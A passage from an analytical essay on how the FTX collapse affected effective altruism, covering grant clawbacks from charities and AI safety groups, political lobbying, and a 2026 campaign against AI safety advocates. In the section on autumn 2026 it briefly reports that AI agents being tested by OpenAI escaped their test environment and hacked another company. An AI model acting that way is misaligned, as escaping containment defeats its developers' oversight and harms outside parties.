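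Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the report as a finding of "no wrongdoing". That fairly describes how the trustees responded to the crisis, but the charity's governance had been weak before the crisis began. Amy Spiller, the Charity Commission's head of investigations, said in a press release from the regulator that the charity was now on a surer footing.

The inquiry also grew beyond FTX after the trustees reported, in February 2023, a safeguarding incident involving a former trustee from before that person joined the board. The Commission examined how the charity had handled the incident and advised it to strengthen its policies further. If FTX had not collapsed, the charity might still have had to report the incident, but probably not during a statutory inquiry.

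Effective Ventures separately hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. It found no evidence that any employee, project leader or trustee had known about the criminal fraud.

Outsiders cannot check this conclusion, because Effective Ventures published nothing else from the investigation. Protos' *FTX-funded charity Effective Ventures agrees to return donations* reported the charity's explanation that publishing more could expose people who had spoken in confidence and waive its legal privilege, which keeps communications with its lawyers out of court. The conclusion is also narrow, because someone could have been unaware of any crime and still have ignored good reasons to distrust Bankman-Fried. Robinson himself acknowledged that knowledge of the crime was not the only concern.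 I would not read too much into Effective Ventures paying for the investigation, since organizations normally pay for investigations of this kind.

### Demands on AI safety groups

Lightcone's case is the best documented, because Habryka discussed it publicly while the estate was suing. Lightcone received about $4 million in FTX grants in 2022 and had spent nearly all of it by the time FTX collapsed, mainly on offices for AI safety researchers and on running LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Habryka offered the estate about $700,000 of the roughly $900,000 Lightcone had left. The estate refused without a counter-offer and later sued for about $5 million. The additional $1 million was a property deposit that FTX had paid, which Habryka said was still held by the company that handled the sale. He had tried to put that company in touch with the estate.

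The complaint also named the Center for Applied Rationality, the charity that legally housed Lightcone. Another defendant was a new corporation that Habryka had set up for future projects. He said it had never done more than hold $50 in a bank account.

Lightcone settled by late 2024, for an amount it put at $1.7 million. Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us* quotes Habryka as saying that Lightcone returned around half of its FTX funding and spent another 15% on legal fees. The grants were $4 million, so the settlement comes to about 43% of them and the fees to about $600,000. Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to AI safety, helped to pay, with part of his contribution to be deducted from later grants to Lightcone. Open Philanthropy had earlier declined to fund a settlement.

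Lightcone had received $4 million and paid out $2.3 million, which still left it about $1.7 million ahead in cash. But it had already spent the grants on work it might not have started without them, so it had to find the $2.3 million elsewhere.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make advanced AI safe, was in an easier position because it had spent little of its $1.25 million grant and had other supporters willing to fill the gap. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC announced that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, whatever its legal status. It set the full sum aside and returned it in 2024, minus legal and administrative expenses. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university research on threats to humanity's survival, also returned FTX funds through a settlement. It published the outcome, which was shared on the movement's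 forum for other grantees who might face claims.

In October 2023 FTX's bankruptcy estate asked the court for permission to subpoena the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reports that FTX had transferred at least $6.5 million to the group in 2022. According to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit*, the payments came between May and September, and the estate complained that the group had rejected its requests. A subpoena would only oblige the group to hand over information, so the motion is evidence of a dispute and legal work, not of a repayment.

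### Lawyers, silence and lost time

When a charity repays a grant, the money goes to FTX's creditors. The hours its director spends with lawyers bring no matching gain to anyone, so for the world as a whole that lost time may matter more than the settlements, even if it is a smaller loss to the charity.

Habryka spent most of his energy for a year on the lawsuit. He also put off starting a new research institute because an organisation that FTX was suing seemed a bad home for it. ARC left $1.25 million unused for more than a year. Giving What We Can also paused campaigns.

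The charities also became less willing to talk. Habryka ignored some of the estate's messages in 2023 because, he said, every bankruptcy lawyer he interviewed told him to wait. They warned that the estate might not yet be able to settle and would use anything he said against him. He later came to think the advice was wrong, and that "my lawyer told me so" is generally a bad excuse for behaving badly. When a commenter asked whether the other defendants had made their own offers, he said he couldn't answer without risking his legal privilege.

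This advice may be sensible for a single defendant, but it can hurt a movement trying to regain trust. Openness may have helped the chemical industry recover from Bhopal. After FTX collapsed, the people who knew most about the movement's dealings with Bankman-Fried had legal reasons to stay quiet. Members were losing trust in their leaders at the time, and silence could have looked like evasion. But the surveys included no direct question about the silence, so its effect on trust is a guess.

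The collapse also contributed to the break-up of Effective Ventures. When Robinson announced the settlement, he also announced that CEA, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and the other projects would become independent organisations with their own leadership, operations staff and governance, which he expected to take one to two years. He wrote that the shared structure had made it easier to launch projects, but the events of 2022 had made its drawbacks much more obvious. He expected some friction as each project built its own version of what it had shared.

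FTX was only partly responsible for this. Several of the projects had outgrown the arrangement, and separating might protect them from one another's problems in future. But they had to separate while they were also trying to win back donors and recruits.

### Charities and professional firms

In May 2026 the law firm Fenwick & West, a former adviser to FTX, agreed to pay the exchange's customers $54 million, and the auditor Prager Metis agreed to pay almost $11.8 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fenwick & West to Pay $54 Million in FTX Collapse Settlement* (2026). Fenwick's payment is about twice what Effective Ventures paid, and is for a different reason. The former basketball player Udonis Haslem, who allegedly promoted the exchange, agreed to pay $420,000. The parties asked a Florida judge for preliminary approval. The Block's *FTX's former law firm, auditor agree to pay $66 million*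 reports that a group of investors claiming more than $500 million in losses asked the judge not to make any order covering their claims until he had ruled on a separate motion.

The customers' case against these defendants depended on accusing them of misconduct, which a settlement doesn't prove. The charities, by contrast, had to repay money because of what FTX had done, and the estate didn't need to accuse them of anything.

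An honest law firm that does $1 million of work for a company that later goes bankrupt can generally keep its fee, because it has the defence of having given value in return. An honest charity that received a $1 million grant may have to return all of it. However, the charity can't owe more than it received, while a firm that helped a fraud could owe far more than its fees.

### The creditors' side

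The charities lost money that FTX had no right to give them, because Bankman-Fried had taken customers' deposits. Customers who lost their savings had no more say in his gamble than the charities did. A commenter discussing Lightcone's case pointed out that the charity at least got some good work out of the grant, while the victims got nothing from it.

Habryka thinks the law treats charities too harshly, and said that several judges who ruled against non-profits had called on Congress to change it. He suggested extending the 1998 protection to gifts from companies and foundations. The commenter replied that this wouldn't have helped in a case like FTX, since the protection doesn't cover actual fraud. He also worried that a very short look-back period would encourage owners of failing companies to give everything away before they filed for bankruptcy, since most people would rather see their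 money go to charity than to their creditors. He was more willing to excuse insolvent individuals who donate, because a company has stricter duties to its creditors.

I think most readers would agree that he is right about cases where a large donor had no credible audit. A grantee receiving millions from such a company can ask questions that its customers cannot. The law's treatment of a small charity is harder to defend when the charity had no means of investigating its donor and has already spent the money.

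The creditors' need became less urgent as FTX's remaining assets gained value. Fortune's *FTX customers will get their money back and more* (2024) reported that most customers would probably receive 118% of their claims. But the estate valued those claims at November 2022 prices, and bitcoin has since risen several-fold, so a customer who had held bitcoin was still much worse off than if FTX had kept it safe. Hedge funds had also bought many claims for a few cents on the dollar, so some of the money that charities repaid presumably went to them rather than to the people FTX had robbed.

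The repayments mattered far more to the charities than to the creditors. Customers lost more than $8 billion. If the estate had divided Effective Ventures' $26.8 million among them in proportion to their losses, a customer who lost $10,000 would have received about $33.

Many grantees may never have heard from the estate. The estate said in court filings that suing many of the smaller organisations that had received FTX money through Effective Ventures would have cost more than it was worth. One forum commenter said the estate's senior lawyers charged $2,000 an hour. At that rate, 25 hours of work would use up a $50,000 grant. According to the blogger Elizabeth in *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, FTX gave about $190 million to philanthropic causes. Effective Ventures, Lightcone and ARC together repaid about 16% of that. The true share is higher, since the estate didn't have to file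 its smaller settlements publicly, but nobody outside the estate can say by how much.

Elizabeth, a freelance researcher, had received $33,000 from FTX and had about a fifth of it left when FTX collapsed. She got one email claiming to be from the estate, which she took for a scam. After the deadline for lawsuits passed in November 2024, she decided to return the unspent money anyway. She argued that modern prosperity depends on people being able to trust one another with money, and that letting a thief's favourite projects keep the proceeds rewards theft, even when the thief meant well. She thought people should keep money they had already earned or spent. One woman she knew had quit her job and moved abroad, assuming that FTX's money would continue, and Elizabeth counted the cost of moving back as money already spent.

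The forum post *IMPCO, don't injure yourself by returning FTXFF money* argues that grantees were no more implicated in FTX's wrongdoing than a plumber who had worked on its building, and had no duty to ruin themselves by returning the money. This seems right about guilt, but the law would still treat them differently because the plumber, unlike the grantees, gave FTX something of value in return for its money.

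A commenter on Elizabeth's post thought that charities had a weaker case than individuals for keeping the money. He argued that if a cancer charity spends a fraudster's $500,000 on research and later repays the same sum, it has funded about as much research as it would have without the donation. This argument holds for a charity with large reserves, which can cover the repayment by spending less later, but a charity without them might have to close, as the one in the invented example nearly did.

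Elizabeth emailed the FTX estate for months at the address it had provided for returning money, but it never replied. She planned to give the money to Feeding America, a hunger charity, because FTX had shown no interest in that cause.

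## Political access and the use of FTX against AI safety advocates

Bankman-Fried was the second-biggest donor to the Democrats in the 2022 US midterm elections, according to Stars and Stripes (2022). The Block's *Lawmakers weigh what to do with Sam Bankman-Fried’s political cash* reported that he gave more than $1 million to lawmakers and another $39 million to outside groups. Ryan Salame, another FTX executive, spent $23 million in the same elections, including several donations to Republicans.

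Bankman-Fried worried about AI, but his political work was mostly about pandemics. He gave at least $27 million (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2022) to Protect Our Future, a political action committee that backed Democrats it thought would champion pandemic prevention. His younger brother Gabe, who had handled constituents' letters for a congressman, founded a lobbying group called Guarding Against Pandemics in 2020. Diamond reported in *Before the FTX Collapse, SBF's Brother Invested Millions to Prevent a Pandemic* (Washington Post) that the brothers and their network had spent at least $70 million on the cause since October 2021. The group used at least 26 lobbyists, and the brothers met Nancy Pelosi, Mitch McConnell and Biden administration officials. In April 2022, Guarding Against Pandemics bought a townhouse on Capitol Hill for about $3.3 million as its headquarters, according to Washingtonian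 (2023).

All this access had achieved little by the time FTX fell. The brothers wanted Congress to spend $30 billion on pandemic preparedness, but the big spending bill of 2021 included nothing close to that, and Senator Joe Manchin then blocked the bill. Election Law Blog quotes a Puck article, written months before the bankruptcy, as saying the effort had "basically failed". Protect Our Future also spent $10.5 million on Carrick Flynn, a biosecurity researcher running for Congress in Oregon, who got less than 19% of the primary vote. It also backed Lucy McBath and Jasmine Crockett, who both won, according to Axios' *Bankman-Fried spent millions on Dem campaigns* (2022).

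Some people in Washington already suspected the brothers' motives. Diamond reports that Sam Bankman-Fried faced questions about whether he was using pandemics to win favour in Congress before asking for the crypto rules he wanted. One adviser to the brothers was certain that Gabe cared about pandemics but was unsure about Sam.

### The pandemic campaign after the collapse

Gabe Bankman-Fried resigned from Guarding Against Pandemics within days. An interim director hoped to carry on in some form, but a communications firm hired by the group stopped work at once. Diamond found that most of the brothers' public health projects had stopped. Many of the staff would not speak publicly because they feared someone might try to reclaim the money. Many of the lobbyists worked for outside firms, so they presumably still had other clients.

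Allies also withdrew. Stanford retracted its announcement of a $1.5 million grant from the FTX Future Fund. The group put its townhouse up for sale, then took it off the market after FTX's new managers alleged that customers' money had paid for it, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Property Linked to FTX Customer Funds Pulled From Market*.

Politicians of both parties gave their FTX donations to charity. The Texas Tribune's *Beto O’Rourke returned $1 million check from FTX’s Sam Bankman-Fried* (2022) reported that Beto O'Rourke, the Democratic candidate for governor of Texas, had already returned $1 million on 4 November 2022, a week before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In February 2023 the FTX estate wrote to politicians and committees asking for the rest, according to Schwartz (2023). But only about a fortieth of Bankman-Fried's own political money had gone directly to lawmakers.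 McBath had defeated Congresswoman Carolyn Bourdeaux in a primary with up to $2 million of help from Protect Our Future. Bourdeaux pointed out that returning donations could not undo elections that the money had already affected.

The costliest loss may have been a California ballot measure. It would have raised the tax on personal income above $5 million by 0.75 percentage points for ten years, providing $500 million to $1.5 billion a year for public health and pandemic prevention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What’s the fate of California’s pandemic preparedness ballot measure* (2023). Groups that Bankman-Fried and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz had funded gave the campaign more than $21 million. By 31 March 2024 the campaign had $28.56 left, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Deals would pull pandemic preparedness, children’s health measures from November ballot* (2024).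 The backers withdrew the measure that June in exchange for a bill that broadened a state medical research programme without giving it new money.

FTX was one of several reasons the measure lost support. The Bond Buyer links the loss to the collapse of Bankman-Fried's businesses, while the Los Angeles Times also cites fading public interest in pandemics. The measure was in trouble before anyone suspected fraud. KFF Health News' *California’s Public Health Tax Is Dead for the Year* reports that the backers had about a million signatures in time for the 2022 election, but deliberately submitted them a day late because inflation had made voters nervous. If they had met the deadline, Californians would have voted on 8 November 2022, three days before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Instead, the measure was still waiting for a vote when a jury convicted Bankman-Fried, its best-known funder. One observer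 of ballot measures told the Los Angeles Times that they would ask voters, "Why does Sam Bankman-Fried get to write the law?"

If the scandal lowered the measure's chance of passing by ten percentage points, which is an invented figure, the expected loss would be between $500 million and $1.5 billion of revenue over the ten years. That is several times the roughly $190 million that FTX gave to philanthropy. But revenue is not the same as good done, and taxpayers would have kept the money.

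Lobbying for pandemic prevention continued without the Bankman-Fried brothers, though the cause had lost its richest advocate. According to the Institute for Progress' *Congress Can Improve our Pandemic Preparedness* (2024), a coalition wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress in January 2024, urging them to renew the main pandemic preparedness law and tighten laboratory oversight.

### The campaign of autumn 2026

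Critics used FTX against pandemic advocates almost immediately. A writer for the Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank, mocked public health leaders who had lost FTX funding as people who wanted money to argue for more lockdowns. The fraud made supporters of lockdowns easier to ridicule, though it had no bearing on whether lockdowns were a good idea.

The clearest uses of FTX in arguments about AI came much later. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* says the movement faded into the background after the collapse. It returned to the news in September 2026 because of a dispute about how fast companies should develop AI. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked another company. In September, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning, and on 12 September Anthropic's chief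 executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the industry to slow down. The heads of several rival companies broadly agreed, but President Trump called the fears a hoax.

Within days, the US defence department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, over a picture of Trump saluting. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump and is his former AI czar, counted organisations linked to effective altruism as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher regulation. Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the movement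 of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that by 17 September the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

Friendly media joined in. According to AFP, the New York Post called the movement a "wacky cult" and the Daily Caller called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel".

The following week a memo about the movement circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work for the White House. The adviser claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts foreigners before citizens, "shrimp over families", and possible machine minds before Americans. The memo also covers abortion and veganism. It names Amodei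 and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the network, though both deny belonging to the movement.

### What the critics argue

Besides the insults, the critics have a real argument, part of which concerns undue influence. The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, makes this case in the most detail. It traced four organisations to effective altruism through their founders, staff or donors. Two of them, the non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise Pacing the Frontier, an open letter in which 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies asked the government on 28 July to slow the automated development of AI. The other two, the research groups METR and Redwood Research, published an outside investigation of the OpenAI incident in August. The newspaper also reported that Anthropic had donated to both of the congressmen,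 one from each party, who introduced AI bills on 23 July.

On this account, a lawmaker who reads the letter, the investigation and the advocacy groups' briefings may think several independent bodies agree, when those bodies share donors and friends. The worry is fair, because an evaluator whose donors all fear AI may find it harder to publish a reassuring result, and an outsider can't easily tell whether that has happened.

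The Stanford Review calls the effort premeditated and orchestrated, but its evidence, largely old forum accounts, former jobs, donations, romances and a marriage, doesn't establish this. People who share a belief often know one another and work for the same organisations, whether or not anyone is coordinating them. OpenAI had also disclosed the hack a month earlier, so readers don't have to rely on METR's account of it. The newspaper itself accepts that the recommendations might well reduce existential risk.

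Prominent effective altruists respond to accusations of conspiracy by saying that nobody runs the movement. AFP reports that it has no leader or spokesperson. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, thinks this is good, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". The lack of a leader is evidence against a secret plan, but not against the simpler complaint that a few donors fund much of the field.

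Critics also argue that advocates exaggerate the risk. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir and an ally of Trump, compared AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, as Yáñez-Richards reported for the news agency EFE. In his view, both movements claim special knowledge, the Marxist-Leninists of where history was going and AI safety advocates of the probabilities, and both conclude that a small, enlightened group must restrain everyone else for their own good. The comparison is extreme, but nobody can check a forecast of human extinction in advance, so people who want to restrict AI because of one are asking others to trust their judgement.

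Peter Singer, the philosopher whose 1972 essay on famine inspired the movement's founders, replies in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that he has never been an AI doomer and has often criticised other effective altruists for paying too much attention to extinction. He cites a 2024 survey of about 1,850 people in the movement, in which 61% would have spent its resources on relieving present suffering and 35% leaned towards long-term causes, which then included AI safety. Concern about AI has since grown both inside and outside the movement. Singer no longer considers controlling AI a long-term question, because AI could do extreme harm without causing extinction.

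Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis, but that global health has received much more money for years. He also admitted that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to honestly misunderstand them.

These replies correct the idea that the movement thinks only about killer robots, but they don't answer Sankar, who objects to the members who do work on extinction risk. A better answer to him is that the people asking for a slowdown are no longer a small group, since the heads of several leading AI companies and most of the American public now say they want one.

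The third argument is about China. Sacks says the regulation these groups want would handicap the United States, and Trump has suggested that opposition to data centres only helps China. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the world might get the same dangerous systems from a less accountable government. Singer agrees that this is the hard part, since no company or country wants to fall behind. He thinks a slowdown has to be global, and that Trump is making cooperation impossible by turning AI safety into a partisan weapon. So the two sides disagree mainly about whether China would agree to slow down and then do so, which has little to do with the character of effective altruists.

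### Old grants and investments as links

The campaign mostly mentions FTX as one of a series of connections. The Stanford Review connects Bankman-Fried to the open letter through Longview Philanthropy and Guidelight. The FTX Future Fund gave $17.9 million to Longview, where Page Hedley was a director from 2024 to 2025. Hedley then became one of the leaders of Guidelight, which supported the letter in July 2026.

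These statements may all be true, but they have almost no bearing on the letter. Hedley became a director more than a year after the Future Fund's staff had resigned. The newspaper doesn't claim that any of the grant reached Guidelight. Some of the money may not have stayed in the movement, since much of the $26.8 million that Effective Ventures repaid to the FTX estate had been meant for Longview.

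Chains of association with FTX are easy to build in a small field. Suppose, with invented numbers, that FTX gave money to one in five AI safety organisations, and that each person in the field has ties to five organisations through jobs, funders or co-authors. If the ties are random, 67% of people in the field have at least one link to FTX, and a letter with five organisers has at least one more than 99% of the time. Finding a link is therefore very weak evidence that FTX or its founder influenced the letter.

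The link to Anthropic is more substantial. In *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, a column on the conservative site HotAir, Strom (2026) points out that Bankman-Fried led a funding round for the company in 2022. A post that Strom reproduces puts the round at $580 million. Strom adds that Bankman-Fried lobbied for crypto regulation with much the same arguments that AI executives now use.

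Strom's parallel is partly fair. People have suspected since 2022 that Bankman-Fried was using a public-spirited cause to gain influence over rules for his own industry, and Anthropic could also benefit from rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. But the investment in Anthropic doesn't show that Amodei is wrong about AI. A rule that protects an exchange's market share and a rule that stops AI agents from hacking strangers would also deserve separate assessments, even if the same lobbyist asked for both.

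The crypto news site Protos made a looser connection in *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*. The article reports that Irreplaceable, a group planning student walkouts at more than 100 colleges, was offering organisers $2,000 a week and did not disclose its donors. It then brings up Bankman-Fried and two other FTX criminals. The closest tie to FTX is that one of the group's strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety, which received at least $6.5 million from the exchange in 2022. The complaint that the group does not disclose its donors is legitimate regardless of any tie to FTX.

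Critics on the left use the scandal differently. The New Republic treats Bankman-Fried as evidence that effective altruism gives rich people a moral excuse for getting richer, though it grants that some of the movement's donors fund worthy projects. Within the same few weeks, different critics used him to accuse the movement of wanting to restrain technology companies and of flattering their owners. He was useful to both groups because almost every reader already knew he was a criminal.

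### Would the attack have happened without FTX?

The White House memo is the best available test of whether the case against the movement depends on FTX, because its author was collecting whatever might discredit the movement. According to Curi and Caputo, the memo makes sure to mention Bankman-Fried but doesn't connect him to its complaints about shrimp, foreigners, abortion and digital minds. Its argument would be the same without him. Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism*, a hostile essay from the same campaign, likewise bases its moral case on Singer's views about infants, animal suffering and the weight that some effective altruists give to future people.

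One of the critics, DataRepublican, has also described how people on the right came to focus on effective altruism, and FTX plays no part in the account. In *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, DataRepublican writes that influencers on X wondered whether the alarm about AI in September was an organised campaign. They traced the funding of non-profits such as METR and kept finding the effective altruism label. They could have traced the grants from Moskovitz and the other donors just as easily if Bankman-Fried had never founded FTX.

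The administration's allies also had reasons to fight AI regulation that were unrelated to philosophy. Mint reports that in May 2026, four months before the campaign, Sacks persuaded Trump to scrap a planned executive order that would have put AI models through an extended government review. Singer suggests that Anthropic may have become a target because in February it refused to lift its restrictions on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that work without human control. Forlini reports that the administration feared losing ground to China and a fall in the stock market, which AI companies had pushed up. She describes the attacks on effective altruism as a way to discredit public anxiety about AI before Congress could pass laws in response to it.

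The timing fits this explanation. Critics could have used FTX against AI safety advocates since November 2022, but the defence department started the dispute about three days after Amodei's essay. A critic who needed to answer a call for a slowdown would probably have attacked the people behind it even without FTX, and there was plenty of other material to use, such as some members' concern for the welfare of shrimp.

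FTX may still have made a difference. Scribner, Yáñez-Richards and AFP all mention the fraud when they explain what effective altruism is, so readers new to the movement learn about the fraud along with its aims. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* does the same, and mentions Bankman-Fried's investment in Anthropic. Accusations that the movement has secret influence may sound more believable because it once championed a man who was secretly taking his customers' money. FTX may also have left the movement with fewer defenders, since 38% of members surveyed after the collapse said they had become less likely to associate themselves with it in public.

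FTX probably did not cause the campaign, but may have made it more effective. A researcher could measure this effect by giving some people the memo with the mention of Bankman-Fried and others the memo without it, then asking whether they would trust an AI safety group's advice. Without such an experiment, nobody can say whether mentioning him reduces trust more than mentioning shrimp does.

### Lawmakers and the public in the same weeks

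While the administration was attacking effective altruism, AI safety advocates were getting more attention from Congress. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of superhuman AI, used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. In September he went to Washington to meet one representative, and about six members of Congress came through the room to ask how much time was left and what they should do. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes this account from New York magazine's Intelligencer. The account is Soares's own, and he would naturally notice new interest in his ideas, but it is specific enough that the members present could contradict it.

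The newsletter also reports that Soares's book persuaded Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, to take the risk of extinction seriously. In 2022, The Texas Tribune listed Casar among the politicians with FTX connections because he had received $6,800 from Gabe Bankman-Fried and an FTX executive. The donations and the scandal do not seem to have discouraged him from engaging with the subject.

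Around the same time, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents. The witnesses included the president of METR, one of the organisations that The Stanford Review had placed inside the effective altruist network. According to an observer quoted in the newsletter, every senator there wanted stricter liability for AI developers and new legislation. One senator asked whether the government should ban AI systems from improving themselves. They were less sure about China. One thought the Chinese government would never let AI get out of control and would stop too, while another thought it did not care about human life. The observer and Mowshowitz both share the witnesses' worries, so their enthusiasm should be treated with some caution.

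Polls show that the public was worried too:

| Poll | Result among Americans |
|---|---|
| Ipsos, published in March 2026, cited by Singer | 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down |
| Politico, September 2026, cited by Forlini | 63% thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity |
| David Shor, autumn 2026, cited by thezvi | 64% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival |

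The Ipsos poll came out months before the OpenAI incident and the campaign against effective altruism, so neither caused this concern. Shor also found that large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action even after he reminded them of the risk from China. Forlini notes that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the administration began its campaign, but the warnings that provoked the campaign could explain that growth equally well.

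People can agree with a worry without voting on it. AI ranked only 22nd of the 39 issues in Shor's list, about level with crime, although its importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year. None of the three questions mentioned effective altruism, so the polls did not measure whether voters who feared AI also distrusted the movement.

The new access doesn't prove that FTX did no harm, for the same reason that ChatGPT makes the recruiting figures hard to interpret. An AI system had just hacked a company, and lawmakers wanted to talk to anyone who had predicted something like it. They might have contacted more people, or done so sooner, if FTX had never collapsed. But any suspicion left over from 2022 didn't keep them away once they thought they needed the advice.

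### Access to one party and access to government

Guarding Against Pandemics is the only clear case of a group losing political access because of FTX. It depended on Bankman-Fried for its money, its director and its standing in Washington, and it lost all three in about a week. The cause of pandemic prevention lost far less than the group did.

Other losses came from a change of administration. In 2022 Congress required the White House to create an office for pandemic preparedness, according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Congressional Hearing Handbook* (2024). Under Trump its staff slowly left, and after a resignation one July the office was empty, Think Global Health reported. Pandemic advocates would have had nobody to meet there even if FTX had been honest.

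The trouble between AI safety advocates and the White House looks more like this second kind of loss. When Anthropic's staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump, officials advised against it because, one of them told Curi and Caputo, Amodei was "a little too weird" for the president. But officials have been divided. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who was worried about AI-led cyberattacks on banks, and Susie Wiles, then chief of staff, were unhappy that Sacks had killed the order on reviewing AI models. Officials like Bessent might be more willing to hear from an advocate who talks about banks and hackers than from one who arrives as an effective altruist.

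Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, according to Freedom Bunker's *They Are F**king Terrified* (2026). This should help people who want AI regulation, but not necessarily effective altruism. Curi and Caputo quote a Democratic donor who has invested in an AI company and who called the movement's beliefs crazy and dangerous. Democrats also have reason to remember Bankman-Fried, who gave most of his publicly known political donations to their side.

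A close alliance with one party would also be risky. About 70% of effective altruists lean left, according to a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, which makes it easier for Republicans to treat AI safety as a Democratic cause. If that view takes hold, advocates could lose their access whenever Republicans win an election. It had not taken hold in the Senate by the time of the hearing on rogue AI, where Josh Hawley, a very conservative Republican from Missouri, displayed a slide about the Hugging Face hack.

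## Other cases: the OpenAI board, attacks on Sam Altman's property and a public resignation

The FTX case combined a crime, a famous culprit and a long list of grants, so it can't show on its own which of these made the blame spread. Three later events each had only some of those features. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI lawfully dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. In April 2026 someone threw a firebomb at Altman's home. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly explained why.

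### The OpenAI board dismisses Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and in 2023 the non-profit's board still controlled the company. Its directors had a duty to make sure that advanced AI benefited humanity, even if that cost investors money. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave almost no details.

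More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its biggest backer, and Altman returned after five days. The employees may have been loyal to him, but they also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

Two of the four directors had close ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of the British Effective Ventures charity. The other two, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, had no comparable ties. Many commentators blamed effective altruism anyway. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, called it the directors' religion and wrote that their misapplication of it could have delayed AI's benefits to the world.

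The directors later gave other reasons. In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about safety processes. She also said he had tried to push her off the board after she published a research paper he disliked. She said the board had kept its plans secret because Altman would have done everything he could to stop them if he had suspected anything.

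Sutskever testified in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting his executives against each other. Much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Sutskever admitted that he hadn't checked some of it with the other people involved. He had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. So the strongest push to remove Altman seems to have come from two senior colleagues with no known place in the movement.

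The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Sam Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board. According to the company's March 2024 summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI never published the full review and had reason to want the matter closed. But Emmett Shear, who ran the company for a few days during the crisis, had also said that the board did not remove Altman over a specific disagreement about safety.

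These accounts weaken the claim that effective altruism caused the dismissal, but the movement is still relevant. The board had six members, so a majority required four votes. If Altman and his ally Greg Brockman had voted against the dismissal, it would have needed the votes of both Toner and McCauley. Their worries about AI may also have made them care more about honesty, since a board can't supervise the safety of a technology if the chief executive misinforms it. During the crisis, Toner told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. The remark followed from OpenAI's charter, but it sounded like proof that she was willing to sacrifice a company for an ideology.

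The directors' silence probably made this worse. Employees and investors wanted an explanation, and when the board wouldn't give one, they inferred it from two directors' past jobs. The timing was also bad, because a jury had convicted Bankman-Fried about two weeks earlier. In the chemical industry, small accidents hurt other firms more after Bhopal than before it, and the same may have happened here.

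Toner and McCauley lost their seats, so people who wanted a cautious board lost two allies. Nobody seems to have measured the harm to the wider movement. Rethink Priorities began its second survey of effective altruists about three weeks after Altman's return, so some of the fall in morale since the first survey may have come from events at OpenAI rather than at FTX.

### The attack on Altman's home

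In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Villalobos (2026) alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses owned by Altman at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026. It started a fire on top of a driveway gate and injured nobody. Moreno-Gama then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair, and told security staff that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found incendiary devices, kerosene and a document.

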